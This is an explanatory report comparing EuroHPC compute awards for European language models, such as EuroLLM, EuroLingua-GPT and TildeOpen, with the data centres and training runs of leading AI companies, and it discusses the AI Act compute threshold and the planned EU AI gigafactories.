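The European Commission launched the Large AI Grand Challenge in November 2023 for young companies that wanted to build large AI models. According to LUMI, four winners (Lingua Custodia of France, Unbabel of Portugal, Tilde of Latvia and Textgain of Belgium) shared €1 million and 8 million computing hours on LUMI and Leonardo. Slator's *Lingua Custodia, Unbabel, Tilde, Textgain Win EC’s Large AI Grand Challenge* reports that each received €250,000 and 2 million hours, and had to train a model from scratch. Unbabel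 was therefore using a prize allocation on Leonardo while it took part in EuroLLM's Extreme Scale project on MareNostrum 5.

Tilde used its hours on LUMI to train TildeOpen, a 30-billion-parameter model that focuses on smaller European languages. Tilde trained it on only 2 trillion tokens. To keep English and other large languages from dominating, the company gave all languages equal weight at the beginning and end of training and used more natural proportions in between.

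#### The awards side by side

GPU hours that teams on LUMI reported themselves may count each AMD module as two GPUs.

| Project | Route | Machine | GPU hours | Dates | Released so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLingua-GPT | Extreme Scale | MareNostrum 5 | 8.8 million | May 2024 – April 2025 | No model under this name |
| EuroLLM | Extreme Scale | MareNostrum 5 | 1.68 million | 2023 project code; models from 2024 and 2025 | 1.7B, 9B and 22B models |
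| EuroLLM, speech and video | Extreme Scale | JUPITER | 2 million | From 2026 | No model confirmed |
| 27B federated model | Unconfirmed | Leonardo | 2.4 million | August 2025, 3 months | No model confirmed |
| 32B federated model | Unconfirmed | LUMI | 3.2 million | November 2025, 3 months | No model confirmed |
| OpenEuroLLM | Finnish national call | LUMI | 1.5 million | Announced May 2025, 1 year | 2.15B reference models, though perhaps not all from this award |
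| OpenEuroLLM | Strategic access | LUMI, Leonardo, JUPITER, MareNostrum 5 | Over 10 million | Announced December 2025 | Intended mainly to prepare the flagship models |
| MultiSynt | AI Factory | MareNostrum 5 | 2 million | December 2025, 1 year | Translated text in 36 languages, partly from earlier awards |
| Large AI Grand Challenge, four companies | Commission prize | LUMI and Leonardo | 8 million in total | From mid-2024, 1 year | TildeOpen 30B, from Tilde |

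## How the awards compare with the compute of leading AI companies

EuroLingua-GPT's award, the largest Extreme Scale allocation known to have gone to a language model, was equivalent to about 1,000 H100 GPUs running for a year. The largest company data centre in late 2026 has the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s. But the award was about three times the compute that the Chinese company DeepSeek reported using for the training run that produced DeepSeek-V3, one of the best open models of 2024.

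### GPUs in use over a year

EuroLingua-GPT's 8.8 million GPU hours are equivalent to 1,005 H100s running continuously for a year (8,760 hours), and EuroLLM's 1.68 million to 192. EuroLLM's newer grant of 2 million hours on JUPITER is equivalent to 228 GPUs running for a year, or 1% of the system's Booster partition.

The best public figures on AI companies' data centers come from Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that estimates their computing capacity from satellite images, permits and company filings. It measures capacity in H100-equivalents, a unit that its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* defines as the peak performance of one H100. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) puts SpaceXAI's Memphis site at 1.11 million H100-equivalents in August 2026, about 1,100 times the average capacity provided by EuroLingua-GPT's award. The site could supply that whole award in eight hours.

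In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* still described Colossus 2 as the world's largest. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, slightly higher in electrical power, but notes that only about 80% of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. An error that large in the computing figure could put the ratio as low as 800 or as high as 1,550, which would hardly change the comparison.

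The gap has grown quickly. According to Epoch AI, the largest site had about 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024, during EuroLingua-GPT's allocation. The project's average was 1% of that. The capacity of the largest site has since doubled about every seven months, so the same award would now be less than 0.1% of it.

Even with the GPUs still to come, the whole EuroHPC fleet would have less than 4% of the computing power of Colossus 2. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Supercomputing Infrastructure* lists 30,324 GPUs in late 2025, excluding JUPITER, and another 27,104 GH200s to come in JUPITER and two other machines. At their 16-bit peak speeds, the 30,324 older GPUs are equivalent to about 14,000 H100s, and the GH200s bring the total to about 41,000.

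| Award, machine or company | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| EuroLLM award on MareNostrum 5, yearly average | 192 |
| EuroLingua-GPT award, yearly average | 1,005 |
| MareNostrum 5 ACC, whole partition | 4,480 |
| JUPITER Booster, whole partition | about 23,600 |
| EuroHPC fleet with the new GH200s | about 41,000 |
| SpaceXAI, all sites, end of 2025 | 615,000 |
| Colossus 2, August 2026 | 1,112,000 |
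| Anthropic, all sites, end of 2025 | 1,190,000 |
| OpenAI, all sites, end of 2025 | 1,743,000 |

The company totals come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which gives a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI. The totals include the chips that run models for users. Serving users took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, so perhaps 870,000 H100-equivalents remained for research and training.

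EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) reports that JUPITER came fifth in the November TOP500 list of supercomputers, but AI companies rarely enter their data centres in that ranking. JUPITER Booster has about 2% of Colossus 2's capacity for AI work.

### Training compute

Training EuroLLM-22B, the EuroLLM flagship of December 2025, took about 5.4 × 10^23 FLOP (6 × 22.6 billion parameters × 4 trillion tokens). The same formula gives 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP for GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in 2020 with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. EuroLLM-22B therefore used only about 1.7 times as much compute as GPT-3, although better data and methods have since made models much more capable for the same amount of compute.

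EuroLingua-GPT's award was enough for a far larger run. At 40% utilisation, 8.8 million H100 hours give 8.8 × 10^6 × 3,600 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4, or about 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP. This is just above the 10^25 threshold at which the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents, even if it releases the model openly. Even with every hour in one run, EuroLingua-GPT would have needed a utilisation of at least 32% to reach the threshold. Since the partners also planned smaller models and scaling studies, they would probably have stayed below it.

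The table compares the awards with finished models. The award figures are upper limits because they assume that a team spends every hour on one run at 40% utilisation.

| Award or model | FLOP | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM-9B | 2.2 × 10^23 | Parameters and tokens |
| TildeOpen 30B | 3.6 × 10^23 | Parameters and tokens |
| EuroLLM-22B | 5.4 × 10^23 | Parameters and tokens |
| *27B federated project, Leonardo* | 1.1 × 10^24 | Whole award |
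| *32B federated project, LUMI* | 1.8 × 10^24 | Whole award |
| *EuroLLM, MareNostrum 5* | 2.4 × 10^24 | Whole award |
| *EuroLLM, JUPITER* | 2.8 × 10^24 | Whole award |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Active parameters and tokens |
| Apertus-70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | Parameters and tokens |
| *EuroLingua-GPT, MareNostrum 5* | 1.25 × 10^25 | Whole award |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Epoch estimate, low precision |
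| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Epoch estimate, high precision |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Epoch estimate, low precision |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Epoch estimate, speculative |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | Epoch estimate |

Some of these estimates are rough because Epoch AI often infers training compute from benchmark scores when a company publishes too little to calculate it directly. When Epoch AI tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Claude Opus 4, it considers values from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP plausible.

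Epoch AI lists the training run of Grok 4 (2025) as the largest known. It used about 900 times as much compute as EuroLLM-22B and 40 times the ceiling of the EuroLingua-GPT award. The leading models of 2026 probably used more, but the available figures are guesses. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a LessWrong forum post, suggests 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for a leading 2026 model, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5.

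The AI Act's threshold is therefore well below the compute used to train leading models. Epoch AI had identified 33 models above it by mid-2025, and its *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a low scenario of 10 and a high scenario of 80.

### The DeepSeek comparison

Few developers publish how many GPU hours they used to train a large model, but Meta and DeepSeek did for models that are now about two years old. Meta's model card for Llama 3.1 405B gives 30.84 million H100 hours, three and a half times the EuroLingua-GPT award. DeepSeek's technical report on DeepSeek-V3 gives 2.79 million H800 hours, less than a third of the award. The H800 is a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same arithmetic speed but slower links between chips.

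DeepSeek-V3 needed so little compute mainly because it is a mixture of experts, a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token. It has 671 billion parameters, but only 37 billion are active for each token, and the rule for estimating training compute uses the active number. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the estimate is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a tenth of the figure for Llama 3.1 405B.

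On paper, the EuroLingua-GPT partners had enough compute to run DeepSeek-V3's training three times, but they released no model under the project's name. EuroLLM-22B's final run needed less than a quarter of its team's main award. The number of compute hours does not look like the main obstacle to a better model in either case, which might suggest that Europe is short of something other than compute.

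But the 2.79 million hours cover only the official training of one model and, according to DeepSeek's report, exclude earlier research and test runs on the model's design and data. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how large this excluded part is at three other companies by comparing what each spent on research and development computing with the likely cost of training the models it released. For MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, the spending figures came from stock market filings.

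| Company | Spending on R&D compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

If DeepSeek's share was in the same range, developing DeepSeek-V3 took between 12 and 29 million GPU hours, or 1.4 to 3.3 times the EuroLingua-GPT award. This calculation is rough because DeepSeek's real share is unknown and the MiniMax figure depends heavily on a guess about one video model, without which it falls to about 12%. Companies behind the frontier might also need fewer experiments, because they can copy what works. Denain and Wu point out that MiniMax's higher share fits that idea but Z.ai's does not.

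At the same study's assumed price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU hour, EuroLingua-GPT's award was worth $13 million to $26 million and EuroLLM's $2.5 million to $5 million. MiniMax, a much smaller company than OpenAI, spent at least five times as much in a year as the larger award was worth.

European teams already save compute by using other developers' models. According to *EuroLLM-22B*, the team generated about 1.7 million synthetic mathematics samples with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, and used open models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta, among others, to write answers for its fine-tuning data. It then removed all step-by-step reasoning from that data. A European team building a strong reasoning model would also need GPU hours for reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many attempts at a problem and learns from the successful ones. Denain and Wu assume much lower utilisation for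 this stage than for pretraining, so the same number of FLOPs would take more GPU hours.

A yearly quota is also less useful than the same number of hours on a dedicated cluster. DeepSeek used 2,048 GPUs and finished pretraining in under two months. That is 46% of the GPUs in MareNostrum 5 ACC, which hundreds of other users share. EuroLLM-22B trained on 400 GPUs. A company can move its chips to a promising experiment within a day, while an award holder has a fixed total that expires after a year.

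The DeepSeek figures show that at least some Extreme Scale awards provide enough compute to train a strong model. An award of EuroLingua-GPT's size is enough for a team that starts with a proven training recipe and makes few mistakes, but discovering the recipe, or repeatedly replacing the model as competitors improve theirs, would take more compute.

### Whether the awards should try to match companies

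One argument for modest awards is that public projects can do work companies neglect without needing 10^26 FLOP of compute. *EuroLLM-22B* argues that most leading models are either closed or released with their parameters but little information about their training data, and that the fully open ones concentrate on English and a few other large languages. A public project can cover all 24 official EU languages, whether or not Maltese or Irish is profitable, and release everything it produces. The EuroLLM team published its filtered web pages, fine-tuning data and code, which other groups can use even if they never run the model.

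The case for training European models is weakest on quality. Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, which anyone can download, did better than EuroLLM-22B on most EU-language tests. A hospital or ministry that just wants a model that works in Slovenian may care less about where the training data came from than about the answers. So the case is strongest for research, translation and users who need to know what went into a model.

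Critics of the current system can argue that Europe divides a small amount of compute among too many projects. EuroLLM, OpenEuroLLM, Tilde and the federated projects have all trained or planned separate models for overlapping sets of languages. Pooling would help only to a limited extent, because all the language model awards described above, including those from other routes, add up to roughly 3 to 4 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation. That is about the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B, and less than a tenth of that of Grok 4. Pooling would also have carried a risk, because all the compute would have gone to one team, and the largest single award so far went to the project that has produced the least.

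The JU also could not close the gap by giving language models more of its existing machines. JUPITER Booster would need about 20 months to match Grok 4's training compute, even if every node worked on nothing else. During that time, climate scientists and physicists would lose access to their fastest European machine, and the model would be out of date by the time it was finished.

The awards therefore make the most sense for training models with about 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP, where a good team can still produce a useful, open model. Apertus-70B, trained on a Swiss national machine outside EuroHPC, is in this range and used about twelve times as much compute as EuroLLM-22B. A few awards of that size, given to teams that have already finished a smaller model, would probably achieve more than many small awards or an attempt to catch up with OpenAI.

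### The planned gigafactories

To address the gap in scale, the EU has a separate programme of AI gigafactories, which the Commission has described as sites with more than 100,000 advanced AI processors each. Verdict quotes Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for technology, calling access to computing on this scale "a strategic necessity for Europe". Interest was high at first, with 76 expressions of interest for 60 sites in 16 member states by June 2025, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories Consultations*.

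The JU opened the formal call for AI gigafactories on 30 July 2026. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) describes up to seven sites that industry-led consortia will build and run. The JU and participating countries will buy computing time at these sites, and hope that this guaranteed demand will attract more than €20 billion of private investment. eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories* reports that four projects could receive up to €500 million each from the EU, and three larger ones up to €1 billion each.

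No gigafactory exists yet, and the JU has not chosen any consortium. The deadline for tenders was originally 12 November, but EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) now gives 3 December 2026 for Lot 2, the larger projects, and 4 February 2027 for Lot 1, because some governments needed more time to commit their share of the money. The JU planned to select the winners in early 2027 and expects them to start operating within 18 months, which means the second half of 2028 at best.

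The tender calls for three to four times as many processors as the most powerful European AI factories have now. If JUPITER is the baseline, that means 71,000 to 94,000 processors, slightly fewer than the advertised 100,000. The sites may also start smaller, since ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* reports that the larger projects have to reach four times the current level only in a second phase, which accounts for up to €800 million of each project's €1 billion.

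Most of that money is not yet available. In *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, Stan (2026) objects that the EU has committed only about €1 billion and that the chips will still be American. The JU expects most of the public funding to come from the next long-term EU budget, which starts in 2028.

The leading companies will also have more compute by then. Each processor in Colossus 2 is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so a gigafactory with 100,000 of them would have about 250,000 H100-equivalents, less than a quarter of what Colossus 2 has today. Seven such sites together would roughly equal the 1.82 million that Epoch AI projects for Colossus 2 alone in early 2027. Newer chips will raise both the European total and the companies' totals. Epoch AI expects the largest site to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents at the beginning of 2028.

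Gigafactories could, however, greatly increase the compute available to the kind of team that now applies for Extreme Scale Access. One twentieth of one gigafactory for a year would provide the equivalent of about 12,500 H100s, more than twelve times the EuroLingua-GPT award.
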